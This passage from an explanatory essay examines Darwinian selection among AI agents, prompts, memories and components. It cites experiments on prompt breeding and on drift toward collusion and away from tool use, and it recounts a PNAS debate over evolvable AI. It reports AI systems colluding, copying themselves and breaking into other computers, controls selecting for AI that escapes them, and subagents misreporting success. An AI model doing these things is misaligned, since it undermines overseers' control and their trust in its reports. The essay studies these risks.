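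Developers can also base selection on groups of related agents rather than on single agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another system covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, guides its search by the performance of whole branches of the family tree. This better accounts for changes that improve performance only in later generations, but it can also credit an agent with improvements its descendants made.

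### When software has compartments

Compartments protected hosts in the replicator models because groups with more hosts produced more new molecules. A software boundary has this effect only if the parts inside stay together and the system copies or deletes them together according to their joint result. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine meets both requirements. A sandbox, which keeps a program from affecting anything outside it, meets only the first, so it can contain damage but, like the unselected droplets, doesn't favour groups with fewer parasites.

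Suppose a company runs 20 copies of the research system, each with its own memory. Once a month, it replaces the five memories that led to the worst answers with copies of the five that led to the best. A misleading lesson may still multiply inside one memory, but it makes the company less likely to copy that memory. Software has an advantage over droplets here because a computer can copy an entire memory, whereas pooling the droplets made them more alike.

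This protection disappears if the memories exchange all their entries every night. It also fails for a tool that all 20 systems download from the same marketplace, because a persuasive description can spread the tool whatever happens to the systems that use it. Selecting memories also takes a lot of testing. Telling a success rate of 66% from one of 70% takes about 1,100 tasks per memory, or 22,000 for all 20.

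### A market that selects prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how a market selects among agents that have no information about it. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers were free but every token of output cost 1.

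When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose prompt was a rewritten version of one from the five most profitable survivors. The same model rewrote the prompts, with instructions to vary them but no information about the market. In a control condition without payments, the researchers replaced two random agents per round with rewritten copies of random others. They ran each condition ten times.

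| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The control matters because rewriting alone may have made the prompts more elaborate. Accuracy in the control rose about half as much as in the market with fines, so selection may explain only part of the improvement in that market, although the control's rise was not statistically significant. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection's effect, since selection seems to have worked against the tendency of the rewriting.

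Accuracy fell in the token market even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model calculates better when it writes out its steps, so prompts that saved tokens, such as "You are a silent calculator", also led to more mistakes. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from the same original agent.

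These prompts meet the test for exploitation only if a correct answer was worth more than about 550 units. Above that value, the 27-percentage-point fall in accuracy outweighed the 149-unit fall in costs per question, so the system score fell. In that case, the parasitism was evolutionary, because the agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. The experiment used one model and one kind of task. The agents never worked together, so the experiment is more like a developer breeding prompts than a working team.

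### Agents that change through experience

Behaviour can also drift without agents being copied. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents mathematics problems to solve directly or with a coding tool. Each direct attempt deducted 0.2 units from the agent's reward, and each attempt with the tool deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem or about 42 on a simple one.

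The agents first worked on up to five simple problems and then on hard ones, with the results of the simple problems still in their context. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small Qwen model, and two versions of the Qwen model that they had trained to use the tool. They trained one version with GRPO and the other with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five simple ones | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
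|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Tool use clearly fell in the Qwen models, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker. The percentages fit a test of 157 hard problems, so the original Qwen model solved only seven fewer. That drop could be chance, although the model's tool use nearly halved. The trained versions solved 21 and 22 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. Han and colleagues conclude that these versions ended up worse than the original model, but the DPO version trailed it by only two problems.

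A second experiment let a strategy spread by imitation. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude, then saw everyone's choices and results. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. The other agents kept what they had. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion then tended to rise when success required two or four colluders, but early failures discouraged it when success required six or eight.

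A colluder gains on average only if the chance that enough others will join is more than half, whereas a parasite in the invasion equation can gain however rare it is. If the other seven agents each collude independently with the same probability, that probability has to exceed about 9% when success requires two colluders in total, 36% for four, 64% for six and 91% for eight. Training that keeps the probability of collusion well below the relevant threshold might be enough to make collusion die out, even if some agents still try it.

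### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about AI that could undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to parasitism, even in very simple systems. They also worry about breeding, because developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might make it harder to control. The traits farmers bred for in animals did not have this effect. Müller and his colleagues also expect any imperfect control to select for AI that escapes it.

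The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS that they overstate how close this danger is, and *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* sets out his case in full. Boudry considers AI domesticated rather than feral. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the benchmarks and so decided which agents would multiply. He argues that selection by many users still counts as breeding, just as countless farmers shaped crops without a common plan. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing without human control would be dangerous, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

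Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledged that these abilities did not evolve, but argued that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, and that regulation should not wait for certainty. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also judged only what they could observe for thousands of years, and that precaution has drawbacks too.

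Much of this concerns only whole AI systems. Copying across computers and whether AI will seek dominance have little to do with a search tool that receives too many citations. But the points about testing and imperfect controls also apply to components. A memory entry that ruins one task in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of causing no failures in 100 tests, and a component can stay below a cost detector's threshold.

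Domestication protects people from feral AI better than it protects a system from exploiting components. Developers who choose which search components to keep based on their citations are breeders in Boudry's sense. They control every copy, but they may still spread a component that makes answers worse. Boudry accepts that people can breed AI for harmful traits, such as the ability to hold users' attention, but attributes the harm to human intentions. In the citation example, nobody wants worse answers, and the harm comes from a poor selection signal.

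Boudry, quoting Eric Drexler, argues more persuasively that AI systems increasingly combine many models that run briefly for one task and have no lasting unity. A subagent that exists for ten minutes leaves no descendants, but its instructions, tools and stored findings may last much longer, so evolution is more likely among these.

Boudry also expects any feral AI to end up in a long arms race with its opponents, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The laboratory evidence is less reassuring, since parasites wiped out the RNA hosts in an ordinary solution and most of the Stringmol populations died out. The hosts that biologists observe in nature descend from those that survived.

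### The comparison with cancer

Cancer is another model for a part that gains at the expense of the whole. A cell acquires mutations that make it divide when the body doesn't need it to, and its descendants inherit them. Cancer cells therefore meet all three conditions for evolution inside one body, although they usually die with it. Bodies limit this danger partly by growing from a single cell, so their cells begin with nearly the same genes. Most of these cells can pass on those genes only by helping the body reproduce. Scoring whole agents similarly makes each component's success depend on the success of the whole agent.

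*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) lists autonomy at many scales among the features that make living things so adaptable. This autonomy means that an organism has to keep aligning its active parts with larger goals, and cancer can be seen as a failure to do so. By this standard, the parts of present machines have too little autonomy for anything like cancer to develop. A calculator tool, for example, has no goals of its own and cannot make another calculator.

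A component such as a memory entry can multiply without any autonomy if something else copies it. Subagents could resemble cancer cells more closely if they were able to create further subagents and save their instructions for later runs. A subagent that reported success too readily might then leave many successors while using up the shared budget. Developers could reduce this risk by letting only the orchestrator save instructions, and only after a check on the final answer.
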